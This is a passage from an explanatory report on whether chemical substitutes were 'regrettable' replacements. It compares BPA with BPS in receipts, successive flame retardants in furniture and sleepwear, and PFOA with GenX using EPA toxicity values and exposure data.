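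This calculation is rough because it assumes that effects grow in proportion to the concentration in the blood and that people handle BPA as piglets do. The human evidence on BPA is unsettled. The European Food Safety Authority's *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health* (2023) compared two studies in which volunteers swallowed BPA and found clearly different blood levels, most likely because one group ate it in cookies and the other in soup. Cookies stay in the mouth longer, and BPA absorbed through the lining of the mouth bypasses the liver. If more BPA reaches the blood from ordinary meals than estimated from the piglets, the gap between BPA and BPS is smaller.

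Receipts complicate the comparison further, because a chemical absorbed through the skin avoids the gut and the first pass through the liver, and BPA then loses much of its advantage. *Dermal Exposure to Bisphenols and Their Analogs*, a 2026 review, reports that BPA passes through human skin slowly and stays in the body longer than a swallowed dose, but finds less evidence on its substitutes. Some BPS does get in. Cashiers who handle receipts made with it have higher levels in their urine after a shift, according to EWG's *Harmful BPA replacements contaminate store receipts*. People may also swallow some BPS, since Food Packaging Forum's *Alternatives have replaced BPA as color developer in food labels* describes experiments in which it passed from printed labels through packaging into food.

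Other BPA relatives may be less harmful. BPAP dissolves poorly in water, so the gut should absorb little of it, and *Bridging the life-course exposome approach* predicts lower blood levels than for BPA at the same dose. A similar structure is a good reason to suspect similar effects on a receptor, but it is a much weaker guide to how much of a chemical reaches that receptor.

### What people's urine contains

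People excrete most of the BPA they absorb within a day, so a urine sample mainly reflects recent exposure. The best American data come from NHANES, a national health survey run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Calafat, Ye and colleagues (2007) reported in *Exposure of the U.S. Population to Bisphenol A and 4-tertiary-Octylphenol* that the 2003–2004 survey found BPA in 92.6% of 2,517 people. *Determining EDC exposure* reports that the average among women fell from 2.8 micrograms per gram of creatinine in 2003–2004 to 1.2 in 2015–2016. Creatinine is a waste product that researchers use to correct for diluted urine.

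NHANES began testing for BPS and BPF only in 2013–2014, years after companies had started to switch. It found BPS in 89% of samples and BPF in 67%. Typical levels of each were a little under a third of BPA's. Women's average BPS level was 0.48 micrograms per gram of creatinine in that survey and 0.53 two years later, a difference well within the margin of error.

Ye and colleagues at the CDC tried to fill in the missing years by testing 616 stored urine samples, given by adults in Atlanta on eight occasions between 2000 and 2014. Average BPA fell from 2.07 micrograms per litre in 2010 to 0.36 in 2014. BPS appeared in 25% of the samples from 2000 and 74% of those from 2014, when it averaged 0.25 micrograms per litre. BPF showed no trend, perhaps partly because it also occurs naturally in mustard. The samples came from volunteers at a single site, some of whom may have given more than once,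 and only 27 were from 2007. Ye and colleagues warned that the trends might not hold nationally.

The results of more recent local studies vary widely. In a 2026 study of rural Americans, *Disentangling the Multifactorial Influences on Diabetes Risk Among Rural Communities*, every participant had measurable BPS and about half had no measurable BPA. *Biomonitoring of bisphenol A, S, and F in urine samples from children* reports BPS in only some Finnish children aged three to six, and BPF in none. In *Temporal and geographic variability of bisphenol levels in humans* (2025), Acevedo, Kahn and colleagues pooled 164 studies to look beyond the countries with good national surveys, and found signs that BPA was increasing, especially in eastern Asia. The pooled studies varied so much that they suspected bias in their own estimates.

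Urine levels can't show why exposure changed. California's Proposition 65 requires warnings about chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States* reports that after the state listed BPA, median BPA fell 15% and BPS, which was not listed, rose 20%. This looks like substitution caused by the listing, but public concern and national changes in products could explain much of it, because concentrations of the surveyed chemicals generally fell nationwide whether or not California had listed them. The European data have the same weakness. *Time Patterns in Internal Human Exposure Data* draws on 29 studies of bisphenols and plots BPA levels in urine against the dates of the restrictions, but even a close match in timing would not establish that the restrictions caused the change.

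### Receipts before and after the European restriction

Thermal paper provides better evidence, because the rule took effect on a fixed date and there are records of what manufacturers sold. France proposed the restriction in 2014, mainly to protect cashiers, and the EU adopted it in 2016. It banned the sale of thermal paper containing 0.02% or more BPA by weight from 2 January 2020. The European Chemicals Agency's *The use of bisphenol A and its alternatives in thermal paper* (2020) tracks the market up to that date.

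| Developer in the paper | 2014 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPA | 247,000 tonnes (58%) | 237,000 tonnes (48%) | 136,000 tonnes (29%) |
| BPS | 64,000 tonnes (15%) | 104,000 tonnes (21%) | 187,000 tonnes (39%) |
| All others | 115,000 tonnes (27%) | 150,000 tonnes (31%) | 154,000 tonnes (32%) |

The amount of BPA paper stayed almost constant for four years. In the last year before the deadline, it fell by 101,000 tonnes while BPS paper grew by 83,000 tonnes. These figures are partly estimates because ECHA had to assume which developers imported paper contained, for example that 90% of Chinese imports used BPA.

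ECHA also forecast that BPS's share would be 61% in 2022, a figure the campaign group EWG repeated. The forecast assumed that three-quarters of the remaining BPA paper would switch to BPS, which the manufacturers' association considered the most likely outcome.

Müller and colleagues tested about 100 receipts, tickets and labels a year that were in circulation in Germany afterwards. BPA fell from 32% of samples in 2019 to 8% in 2020 and to none in 2024. BPS rose from 12% in 2019 to 38% in 2020 and 48% in 2024. The most common alternative was Pergafast 201, a developer that is not a bisphenol. It peaked at 56% of samples in 2021 and fell to 27% by 2024. The results confirm that the switch to BPS was large and lasting, but they don't show exactly how far off ECHA's forecast was, because the percentages are based on the number of items rather than tonnage and the samples were not randomly selected.

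Switzerland banned BPA and BPS in thermal paper in 2020. According to *Evaluating the efficiency of the 2020 ban of BPA and BPS*, BPA's share of samples fell from 82.2% in 2013–2014 to 10.8% in 2021. BPS rose from 3.1% to 19.1% despite the ban, but the main replacement was Pergafast 201, at 60.3%. The Swiss Federal Office of Public Health describes Pergafast 201 as less toxic than either bisphenol, but ECHA lists it as toxic to aquatic life with long-lasting effects, and in 2020 Belgium was due to evaluate it as a possible hormone disruptor.

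### A strict limit for BPA and none for most substitutes

In 2023 EFSA cut its tolerable daily intake for BPA from 4 micrograms to 0.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, a 20,000-fold reduction. It had based the old figure on changes in the kidneys of mice and based the new one on effects on the immune system. The European Environment Agency reports that a research programme found BPA in the urine of 92% of adults tested in 11 countries, at levels above the new threshold.

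Several authorities disputed the new limit, including Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment and the European Medicines Agency. Critics said that EFSA had not clearly connected the immune effect to any illness, and that other studies did not consistently find harm at very low doses. Less than a decade earlier, EFSA, the FDA and Health Canada had judged that BPA in the diet posed no risk to the general population.

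If the critics are right, regulators may have overstated the danger of BPS and BPF as well, because much of the case against them is that they resemble BPA. But there is direct evidence on BPS. Belgium required companies to test it further and in 2019 proposed classifying it as toxic to reproduction, and the EU has since listed it as a substance of very high concern. DHI's *Risk assessment of developers in thermal paper* describes a Danish screening of six developers in which researchers concluded that BPS may have the same hazardous effects as BPA. For most other substitutes, there is too little evidence to tell whether the hazard is real or overstated.

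Most BPA replacements also have no tolerable daily intake. A risk assessor who divides exposure by the limit will find that nearly every European gets too much BPA, but can't do the calculation for BPAP or BPS-MAE. BPA therefore clearly looks worse because it has been studied more. The EU has since banned BPA in food packaging through a measure that also covers other hazardous bisphenols.

### Whether the switch was regrettable

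European receipts are the clearest case of regulation shifting use away from BPA. BPA sales hardly changed until the deadline approached, and BPA then disappeared from the German samples. American companies were often responding to customers and publicity, so regulation explains much less of the change there.

BPS was also far less studied than BPA when the switch began. By 2006, when the American receipt maker changed over, only about half a dozen of the studies that Rochester and Bolden later collected had tested BPS, and just two of those used animals (one on rats and one on water fleas). This early work had already shown that BPS acted as an oestrogen.

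It is hard to say whether BPS does as much harm as BPA. The two have similar hazards. BPS is weaker in cell tests, but a larger share of a swallowed dose probably reaches the blood than with BPA. No study has followed comparable groups of people exposed to one or the other and counted illnesses.

Whether the switch from BPA to BPS in receipts increased total harm depends on how harmful BPS is relative to BPA. In 2019, BPS paper replaced 82% of the tonnage that BPA paper lost, or about 65% measured by the weight of the developer itself. Ignoring any harm from the other developers, total harm would therefore rise if BPS were more than 1.2 to 1.5 times as harmful as BPA to the people who handle the paper.

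The threshold is higher among the Atlanta volunteers. Their average BPA fell by 1.71 micrograms per litre between 2010 and 2014, while their average BPS could have risen by at most 0.25. If urine captures a similar share of each chemical, BPS would have to be about seven times as harmful per microgram to cancel the benefit of the fall in BPA. The cell tests suggest a ratio well below seven, but adding the piglet results raises it well above seven. A study that gave the same volunteers both chemicals, by mouth and through the skin, would do more to settle this than another urine survey.

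## Flame retardants: product testing, blood samples and animal studies

Thermal paper doesn't work without a developer, so paper makers who removed BPA from receipts had to replace it. American furniture makers also needed an additive, because untreated foam failed a California fire test. The test stayed in force for almost 40 years, while the industry moved from one chemical to another to pass it.

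Flame retardants are chemicals that make fabric, foam or plastic harder to ignite or slower to burn. Many are "halogenated", meaning they contain a halogen such as bromine or chlorine, and these seem to work by interrupting the chain of reactions in a flame. Manufacturers usually mix flame retardants into the material without bonding them to it, so they gradually escape and settle in house dust. Small children take in a lot of that dust because they play on the floor and put their hands in their mouths.

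### Tris in children's sleepwear

The US government set a flammability standard for small children's sleepwear in 1972 and extended it to larger sizes in 1975. Laboratories held a gas flame to the bottom edge of the fabric for three seconds, and the charred part could be no longer than seven inches, even after 50 washes. *Flame-Retardant Additives as Possible Cancer Hazards* (Blum and Ames, 1977) describes the resulting shift to synthetics. In 1971, cotton and polyester-cotton blends made up 83% of children's sleepwear. By 1975, the blends had gone, cotton had fallen to 13% and synthetics made up the rest. Wool resists fire naturally, but it failed the test because laboratories had to dry the fabric in an oven first.

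Brominated tris, a phosphate group with three bromine-containing side chains, was the cheapest way to make polyester pass flammability tests. Manufacturers used it on about half of children's sleepwear, and a pair of pyjamas could hold six grams of it loose on the surface. Manufacturers typically ran only short-term toxicity tests on such chemicals. Blum and Ames exposed *Salmonella* bacteria to brominated tris, together with liver enzymes that mimic how the body metabolizes chemicals, and found it caused mutations. Results from this test agreed with animal cancer studies about 90% of the time.

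In April 1977 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the US regulator of household goods, banned children's clothing treated with brominated tris after a two-year feeding study found that it caused cancer in animals. CPSC (1977) estimated that 18 million treated garments were on sale and as many as 120 million were in people's homes. It exempted garments that families had already washed, because three washes remove much of the chemical. But washed garments could still expose children. Blum, Gold and colleagues (1978), in *Children absorb tris-BP flame retardant from sleepwear*, found a breakdown product of the chemical in the urine of ten children who wore or had worn treated sleepwear, and eight of them were wearing well-washed garments. A sample of ten is enough to show that children absorb the chemical through the skin or mouth, but not how much cancer it might cause.

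The flammability standard stayed in force after the ban. Manufacturers could have met it with fibres that resist fire without additives, such as modacrylic, which the CPSC listed for parents, but some used chlorinated tris, which has the same phosphate core as brominated tris with chlorine in place of bromine. In late 1977 shops were selling some sleepwear treated with brominated tris and some with chlorinated tris, and in 1978 researchers reported that chlorinated tris caused mutations in the same bacterial test. Manufacturers withdrew chlorinated tris from children's sleepwear in the late 1970s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lists flame retardant as a carcinogen* (2011). A court had meanwhile overturned the ban on brominated tris, but manufacturers never used it in pyjamas again, according to a documentary by Retro Report, an American news organisation.

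The CPSC's ban covered only clothing. About two-thirds of the brominated tris made in the United States in the 1970s went into fabric for children's clothes, and the rest into products such as furniture foam, carpets and car interiors, according to EFSA's *Update of the risk assessment on emerging and novel brominated flame retardants*. American production had ended by 1986. Silent Spring Institute (2019), a research group that studies chemicals in the home, reported brominated tris in the dust of 75% of the homes it tested about three decades after the ban.

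### How one fire test kept the market going

California's furniture standard, Technical Bulletin 117 (TB 117), took effect in 1975. It required the polyurethane foam inside furniture to withstand a small open flame for 12 seconds, with little loss of foam and no burning after the flame was removed. Because the test applied to the foam, manufacturers couldn't pass by using a more fire-resistant cover and relied on additives instead. *Why is it So Difficult to Choose Safer Alternatives for Hazardous Chemicals?* reports that many of them applied the standard to everything they sold in the United States to avoid making separate products for California.

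*Reconciling chemical flame retardant exposure and fire risk in domestic furniture* points out that retardants cost much more than the foam they protect, so manufacturers have little reason to add more than they need to pass the test. The test therefore largely determined how much retardant the industry bought. When a regulator removed one chemical, foam makers still needed something else to pass the test, so the displacement share *s* was probably close to 1.

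For most of this period, the main flame retardant in foam was PentaBDE, a mixture of polybrominated diphenyl ethers (PBDEs). Manufacturers in the United States and Canada used about 46,000 tonnes of it between 1970 and 2004, mainly in furniture, according to *Hand-Me-Down Hazard*. An accident in the 1970s had given an early warning about similar chemicals, the polybrominated biphenyls, which lack the oxygen atom that joins the two rings in PBDEs. A Michigan company accidentally shipped a retardant made of them in place of a cattle-feed additive, and less than 1,000 pounds of it led to the destruction of about 30,000 cattle and 1.5 million chickens.

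In the 1990s researchers found that PBDEs were building up in food chains and in people. The molecules resemble thyroid hormones, and in experiments on rodents, fish and birds they affected those hormones and brain development. The EU and California had both banned PentaBDE by 2004. Chemtura, its only American manufacturer, agreed with the EPA to stop making it by January 2005. The company had already launched a replacement, Firemaster 550, in 2003, according to *Urinary Tetrabromobenzoic Acid (TBBA) as a Biomarker of Exposure*.

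### What chemists found in couches and baby products

No law required manufacturers to say which retardants their products contained. For *Novel and High Volume Use Flame Retardants in US Couches* (2012), Stapleton, Sharma and colleagues asked volunteers across the United States to cut a small piece of foam from a couch they had bought new. They received 102 samples from couches bought between 1985 and 2010, and analysed them without knowing where or when each couch had been bought.

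| Retardant in the foam | 41 couches bought 1985–2004 | 61 couches bought 2005–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| PentaBDE | 18 (44%) | 1 (2%) |
| Chlorinated tris | 12 (29%) | 34 (56%) |
| Firemaster 550 | 2 (5%) | 13 (21%) |
| Organophosphate mixtures without bromine or chlorine | 0 | 10 (16%) |
| None, or only a trace | 11 (27%) | 4 (7%) |

The table counts couches with two retardants in both rows and leaves out one couch treated with V6, another chlorinated retardant. The only couch from the later period with PentaBDE dated from 2005. The increase in chlorinated tris was unlikely to be due to chance.

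Chlorinated tris was already in more than a quarter of the older couches, although it is often described as having returned after the phase-out. It had disappeared from pyjamas but was still used in foam. Firemaster 550 was also found in couches that owners dated to 2002 and 2003, so the move away from PentaBDE may have started before the phase-out, although one or two owners could have misremembered the year.

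Couch foam treated with chlorinated tris contained about 44 milligrams of the chemical per gram on average, compared with about 20 for PentaBDE. A manufacturer who switched from PentaBDE to chlorinated tris was therefore putting roughly twice as much retardant into each couch.

Stapleton and colleagues had already tested foam from 101 baby products that also had to meet TB 117, such as nursing pillows, high chairs and baby carriers. They reported in 2011 that 80% contained a retardant, and all but one of those retardants were halogenated. The survey covered products parents owned at the time, so it can't show how baby products changed after the phase-out.

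The couch samples are good evidence of which chemicals manufacturers used, and they make it clear that PentaBDE gave way to several others. They are weaker evidence on three other points:

- **National shares.** The volunteers came through email lists and requests at lectures and meetings, and may have differed from other buyers. Stapleton and colleagues warned that their results might not apply to the whole country, but they also suggested that about half of the couches in American homes contain chlorinated tris. A volunteer sample can't support that estimate.
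- **Cause.** The share of couches with a retardant rose from 73% to 93%, which the loss of PentaBDE can't explain. Before 2005, treatment seemed to be more common in couches bought in California, and afterwards there was no significant difference. Stapleton and colleagues thought that TB 117 was becoming a national standard in practice. This would have increased sales of the replacements even without a phase-out. The older group also covers 20 years, so it can't show whether chlorinated tris was already becoming more popular by 2004.
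- **Exposure.** The amount of a chemical in the foam is not the amount that people absorb.

Loss of retardant from older couches before the test is unlikely to explain much, because Stapleton found that PentaBDE still made up about 4% of the weight of foam from a couch more than two decades old.

The newest retardants were also difficult to measure, which made people's exposure to them harder to track. Eight of the later couches contained a mixture with four main ingredients. The chemists had no reference samples for two of these, so they had to work out the likely structures themselves. The mixture's composition resembled that of a commercial product listed in the EPA's 2005 screening of PentaBDE replacements. Part of Firemaster 550 also went unmeasured for lack of a reference sample.

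### Levels in people

PBDE levels in people have been as much as 10 times higher in the United States than in Europe, probably because the Americas used the vast majority of the world's PentaBDE. *A Comparison of PBDE Serum Concentrations in Mexican and Mexican-American Children* reports that levels of the main PentaBDE ingredients in house dust were 7 to 10 times as high in California as elsewhere in the United States and Canada, and attributes this to TB 117. This fits the couch results, although other differences between the places could also explain the gap.

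Good data on chlorinated tris (also abbreviated TDCPP) came late. Betts (2013), in *Exposure to TDCPP Appears Widespread*, described two studies that included some of the first measurements of its breakdown product in urine, more than 30 years after it had left children's sleepwear. EWG later reported that studies of samples collected over time showed a major increase in Americans' exposure to chlorinated tris over about a decade. EWG campaigns against such chemicals, but the couch results would also lead us to expect an increase. Some of it may have come from other sources, such as car seats.

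Blood levels of PBDEs and urine levels of chlorinated tris can't be compared directly. PBDEs stay in the body for years, so a blood sample partly reflects furniture that a family bought long ago. The body breaks down and excretes chlorinated tris much faster, so urine levels, like those of BPA, reflect recent exposure. After a switch from PBDEs to chlorinated tris, urine levels of the substitute would rise quickly while blood levels of PBDEs fell slowly, and people would carry both for some years.

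### Firemaster 550 and the other replacements in the laboratory

Firemaster 550 has four main components. Two are the brominated compounds TBB and TBPH. TBPH is a phthalate with the same skeleton as DEHP, a common plastic softener. The other two are organophosphates: triphenyl phosphate and a group of closely related molecules. Triphenyl phosphate was already used in furniture before Firemaster 550. Stapleton and colleagues found it in foam treated with PentaBDE, and also in the organophosphate mixtures without bromine or chlorine, so replacing one product with another left some of the ingredients unchanged.

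Studies in rats and other laboratory systems have linked Firemaster 550 to harm to the developing nervous system, hormone disruption and increased body fat. *Developmental Exposure to the Flame Retardant Mixture Firemaster 550* reports that male rats exposed during development had weaker bones as adults, though females did not. Such experiments show that the mixture can harm a developing animal, but they don't identify the component responsible when the animals receive all four together. A result in only one sex also needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

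Few studies test the replacements and PBDEs side by side. Weis (2016), of the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, cited the institute's research on zebrafish behaviour in *The Value of Alternatives Assessment* to argue that many substitutes for brominated retardants "may be as concerning" as the originals. Zebrafish are useful for comparing many chemicals quickly, but the result is a reason for further tests, not an estimate of human harm. *Project TENDR* (2016) counted PBDEs among the chemicals with strong evidence of harm to children's brains, and said that nobody had adequately assessed the replacements for this.

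The other organophosphates have become some of the most common retardants in furniture, textiles, mattresses and electronics, according to *Toxicity Assessment of Organophosphate Flame Retardants Using New Approach Methodologies* (2025), but their overall hazard is still poorly understood. Some studies have linked certain ones to hormone disruption, preterm birth and asthma, according to *Chemical exposures from upholstered furniture with various flame retardant technologies*.

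Chlorinated tris is different because people already knew a good deal about it. Besides the 1978 mutation results, there was evidence of cancer in rats. A 2006 CPSC staff assessment estimated that treated furniture gave adults a lifetime cancer risk of 300 in a million. The agency considered anything above one in a million relevant to regulation. The assessment also estimated that children were getting five times the acceptable daily dose for effects other than cancer. These estimates depend on modelled exposure, so they could be far from the true values. California added the chemical to its Proposition 65 list of carcinogens in 2011, over manufacturers' objections.

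### The fire-safety argument and the revised test

If flame retardants prevent some furniture fires or give people more time to escape, removing them could lead to more deaths. In *New Thinking on Flame Retardants* (Betts, 2008), Richard Gann, a fire researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explained that once a fire gets through a chair's cover and into the foam, nearly everything in the room can soon ignite at once. British fire deaths rose from 506 in 1960 to 1,035 in 1980 as foam replaced natural fillings, and researchers attributed most of the increase to toxic smoke. Even as it banned brominated tris, the CPSC reported that children in flame-resistant sleepwear suffered significantly less severe burns.

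Critics reply that evidence about sleepwear or the danger of foam doesn't show that TB 117 worked. The test exposed bare foam to a candle-sized flame, but in a real fire the cover usually burns first, and the foam then faces a much larger flame. A retardant that passes the test may do little against that larger flame. Critics also argue that halogenated retardants can make smoke more toxic by interrupting combustion before it is complete. Both objections are plausible, and the first is particularly strong because the test differs from the fires it was meant to prevent, but neither shows that retardants have no benefit.

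California revised the standard in 2013, effective January 2014. The new version replaced the open-flame test with a smouldering test, in which a lit cigarette rests on a small mock-up of the furniture. According to *Identifying Chemical Groups for Biomonitoring*, manufacturers can pass by choosing a suitable cover fabric or putting a barrier between the cover and the foam, so they no longer need to add chemicals. The revision didn't ban any retardant, and campaigners later petitioned the CPSC to restrict halogenated ones as a class.

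Retardants remain in homes after a rule change removes the need for them. In more than 1,000 foam samples collected between 2014 and 2016, chlorinated tris was still the most common retardant in furniture, and some samples still contained PentaBDE. People keep furniture for many years, and recyclers turn old foam into new products, so these samples are weak evidence of what manufacturers were adding after the revision. Britain is a rough comparison. Its 1988 regulations still require both fabric and filling to resist ignition, most manufacturers use retardants to comply, and its house dust has some of the highest concentrations in the world.

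The effect of the revision on fire deaths is harder to establish. Treated couches remained in use for years after 2014, so any loss of protection would appear gradually. Deaths also depend on how many people smoke, whether they have working smoke alarms and how quickly firefighters arrive. Comparing national fire deaths before and after 2014 would not separate the effect of the revision from these other factors. A more informative study would compare fires that started in treated and untreated furniture of similar age.

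### Whether the replacements were regrettable

The PentaBDE phase-out clearly moved use to other retardants. PentaBDE's share of the sampled couches fell from 44% to 2%, but the share with no retardant also fell, so there is no sign that manufacturers responded by using less retardant. The bans and the voluntary agreement explain why PentaBDE disappeared, and manufacturers replaced it because they still had to meet TB 117.

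Firemaster 550 was much less studied than PentaBDE when it came into use. The problems with chlorinated tris, however, had been public since the 1970s. Cadmium's problems were also already known when it was used in children's jewellery.

It is hard to say whether the replacements were as harmful. PBDEs last longer in the body, and there is stronger evidence that they affect children's brains, while the main concern with chlorinated tris is cancer. Suppose chlorinated tris replaced PentaBDE in every couch, so that *s* is 1. Because manufacturers used about 2.2 times as much of it, total harm would rise if a gram of chlorinated tris in the foam did more than about 45% of the harm of a gram of PentaBDE. Nobody has measured that ratio. Because PBDEs are so persistent, it is quite possibly below 45%, in which case the phase-out was still worthwhile even though the substitute was a suspected carcinogen.

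The 2013 revision lets manufacturers pass without an additive, which reduces *s* for new furniture. Any fall in *s* reduces chemical harm whichever retardant is worse, so the revision doesn't depend on that ratio in the same way. The remaining downside is the loss of any fire protection the old additives provided.

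## PFAS: water monitoring and changing toxicity limits

The EPA has published toxicity reference values for PFOA, one of the best-studied PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances), and for GenX, PFOA's main substitute in making fluoropolymers. These values seem to make relative harm easier to estimate for PFAS than for flame retardants, but the ranking of the two chemicals has reversed twice since 2018.

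PFAS are a family of thousands of synthetic chemicals that manufacturers have used since the 1940s in firefighting foams, stain-resistant coatings and food packaging, and to help make other products. Factories used PFOA, for example, in making fluoropolymers, the plastics in non-stick pans and cable insulation.

### Long and short chains

A typical PFAS molecule is a chain of carbon atoms with an acid group at one end and fluorine atoms where most organic chemicals have hydrogen. The carbon-fluorine bond is among the strongest in organic chemistry, and the fluorine atoms also shield the carbon chain, so bacteria, sunlight and the body's enzymes can barely break it down.

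PFOA and PFOS, the two most studied PFAS, each have eight carbon atoms. Chemists usually call a PFAS "long-chain" if it is a carboxylic acid with at least eight carbons, like PFOA, or a sulfonic acid with at least six, like PFOS. PFBS, which replaced PFOS in some stain repellents, has four carbons. GenX has six, with an oxygen atom interrupting the chain. Strictly, GenX is DuPont's trade name for a manufacturing process, but people use it for the main chemical involved, HFPO-DA.

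Shorter-chain PFAS were favored as replacements because the body gets rid of them faster. The kidneys filter PFOA out of the blood but then reabsorb much of it, so its level in a person's blood takes about 2.3 years to halve, compared with about a month for PFBS. The EPA's *Human Health Toxicity Assessment for GenX Chemicals* (2023) reports that GenX seems to accumulate less in people than PFOA does, but is about as persistent in the environment and more mobile, so it can travel further in groundwater. Switching from PFOA to GenX could therefore reduce build-up in the body but contaminate water more widely.

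### The PFOA phase-out

In January 2006 the EPA asked eight companies, including DuPont and 3M, to cut PFOA and related chemicals in their emissions and products by 95% by 2010, and to work towards eliminating them by 2015. All eight joined the voluntary programme within weeks and later said that they had met its goals. According to the EPA's *Fact Sheet* on the programme, most stopped making and importing long-chain PFAS and moved to alternatives, while others left the industry. ISHN, a workplace-safety magazine, reported that companies had developed more than 150 replacement chemicals by the time of the interim results. Companies outside the programme could still make or import PFOA.

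GenX was a new chemical, so it needed the premarket review that older chemicals were exempt from under the Toxic Substances Control Act. DuPont notified the EPA in 2008 and submitted tests that included 28-day studies in mice and rats. The EPA allowed production under a 2009 order that required longer studies, and DuPont began switching to GenX that year. DuPont's 90-day study and reproduction study, both in mice, followed in 2010, and its two-year cancer study in rats followed in 2013. This history comes from the EPA's *Human Health Toxicity Values for Hexafluoropropylene Oxide (HFPO) Dimer Acid* (2021), which gave the agency's first final reference value for GenX, 12 years after the switch began.

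The review produced data, which most of the chemicals in earlier sections lacked, but the most important data came after the decision to switch.

### GenX in the Cape Fear River

DuPont's factory near Fayetteville, North Carolina, which became part of a new company called Chemours in 2015, stands on the Cape Fear River. In the summer of 2012, a team led by the EPA chemist Mark Strynar found GenX in the river and its tributaries. Routine monitoring tests for a fixed list of chemicals, which didn't include GenX. Strynar's team instead measured the masses of unknown molecules precisely enough to work out their formulas.

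Other researchers then sampled three drinking-water plants in the river basin between June and December 2013. At one of them, GenX averaged 631 parts per trillion (nanograms per litre). In August 2014, they found 400 to 500 parts per trillion in that plant's incoming water and after every stage of treatment, including ozone, carbon filtration and ultraviolet light, so customers' drinking water contained nearly as much GenX as the river.

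An 80-kilogram adult who drank 2.5 litres a day of water containing 631 parts per trillion would take in about 20 nanograms per kilogram of body weight a day. That intake is a fifth of the safe dose North Carolina used to set its drinking-water goal, a quarter of the EPA's 2018 draft value and almost seven times the EPA's final 2021 value.

GenX also spreads through the air. In early 2018, state officials found 810 parts per trillion of it in rainwater five miles from the Fayetteville factory. Researchers found GenX in surface water up to 24 kilometres from another plant, in West Virginia.

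Chemours told the state that the factory had been discharging GenX into the river for several decades as a by-product of other processes. Some of the contamination therefore predates the use of GenX as a substitute for PFOA, and the 2013 measurements can't separate the two sources.

### Two reversals in six years

The EPA has published the following reference values, in nanograms per kilogram of body weight a day. Lower values are stricter.

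| Date | PFOA | GenX | Apparent ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | 20 | 80 (draft) | GenX 4 times less toxic |
| October 2021 | 20 | 3 | GenX about 7 times more toxic |
| April 2024 | 0.03 | 3 | GenX 100 times less toxic |

In milligrams, the unit the EPA uses, the PFOA value fell from 2×10⁻⁵ to 3×10⁻⁸, and the final GenX value is 3×10⁻⁶.

The EPA's 2021 toxicity value for GenX received the most attention. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Declares GenX Most Toxic of ‘Forever Chemicals’ Quartet* (2021) compared it with the agency's values for PFOA, PFOS and PFBS. Readers could easily have concluded that industry had replaced a dangerous chemical with a worse one.

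The EPA's *Drinking Water Health Advisory for Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA)* (2016) relied on a study in which pregnant mice swallowed PFOA on days 1 to 17 of gestation. At the lowest dose, 1 milligram per kilogram a day, their pups had less bone formation in the toes, and the males reached puberty four days early. The mothers' blood contained an average of about 38 milligrams of PFOA per litre.

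The EPA then asked what daily dose would produce the same concentration in a person. Once levels are steady, the dose equals the concentration multiplied by the clearance, the volume of blood that the body in effect cleans of the chemical each day. For PFOA, the clearance is

*0.17 × 0.693 ÷ 839.5 = 0.00014 litres per kilogram a day*

where 0.17 is the volume (in litres per kilogram) through which PFOA spreads in the body, 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, and 839.5 days is the half-life. Multiplying by 38 gives a human dose of 0.0053 milligrams per kilogram a day, almost 200 times lower than the dose the mice swallowed, because people keep PFOA for so much longer.

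For GenX, the EPA used the 2010 mouse study, in which 0.1 milligrams per kilogram a day caused no liver damage. It had no comparable human half-life, so it scaled the dose by body weight to get a human dose of 0.01 milligrams per kilogram a day. It then divided each human dose by its safety factors.

| | PFOA, 2016 | GenX, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting dose for people (mg/kg/day) | 0.0053 | 0.01 |
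| Differences between people | 10 | 10 |
| Differences between animals and people | 3 | 3 |
| Even the lowest dose tested did harm | 10 | none |
| Short study, lifelong exposure | none | 10 |
| Missing studies | none | 10 |
| Total safety factor | 300 | 3,000 |
| Reference value (mg/kg/day) | 0.00002 | 0.000003 |

Before the EPA applied safety factors, PFOA looked about twice as toxic as GenX. The tenfold factor for missing studies alone reversed that order. Without it, the GenX value would have been 30 nanograms, slightly more lenient than PFOA's 20. The EPA applied the factor because it had too few studies of GenX's effects on immunity and development.

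The EPA did not apply that tenfold factor to PFOA, partly because of its "extensive human data". Yet it didn't use those data to set the 2016 toxicity limit. It judged them too uncertain because researchers knew how much PFOA was in people's blood but not what doses they had taken in, those blood levels had already been falling, and most people carried other PFAS as well.

By 2024 the EPA was willing to base its reference value for PFOA on human studies, and the value fell by a factor of almost 700. The EPA's *Human Health Toxicity Assessment for Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA)* (2025), a fact sheet on the new assessment, lists three effects behind the value: weaker responses to tetanus and diphtheria vaccines in children aged five to seven, lower birth weight, and higher cholesterol in adults.

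Minnesota's calculation shows how human evidence can change a toxicity limit so much. The Minnesota Department of Health started from 2.8 nanograms of PFOA per millilitre of human blood, based on reduced antibodies to a childhood vaccine. That is about 14,000 times lower than the concentration in the EPA's mice. It then used a total safety factor of 3, compared with the EPA's 300 in 2016. The lower starting point made the limit 14,000 times stricter, but the smaller safety factor made it 100 times more lenient, so Minnesota's limit should be roughly 140 times stricter than the EPA's 2016 one.

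The EPA's estimate of cancer risk from PFOA changed even more. In 2016 the agency based it on testicular tumours in rats. In 2024 it used kidney cancer in people, and the estimated risk per unit of dose was more than 400,000 times higher. In 2016 the EPA described the cancer evidence for PFOA as "suggestive", the same term it used for GenX in 2021.

These values are also disputed. Agencies and scientists have estimated safe daily doses of PFOA from 0.0015 to 160 nanograms per kilogram, a roughly 100,000-fold range. A small drop in antibodies is not an illness, and people with more PFOA in their blood may differ in other ways. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) petitioned the EPA on behalf of Chemours to correct the 2021 GenX assessment, which it said "significantly overstates" the risk to people. One long-running argument is that some liver effects in rodents arise through a receptor to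 which people respond less strongly. The EPA had concluded that the liver damage was relevant to people, and EPA (2022) defended the value by citing two independent peer reviews and the National Toxicology Program's re-examination of the liver slides.

### Why the ratio is not relative harm

The ratio of the two reference values is an unreliable estimate of *r*, the substitute's harm relative to the original. On the 2021 figures, *r* would be about 7, and total harm would rise if more than 15% of the abandoned use moved to GenX. On the 2024 figures, *r* would be 0.01, so even a complete switch would remove 99% of the harm. The EPA's value for GenX was the same on both dates, so the difference comes entirely from the revised value for the original chemical.

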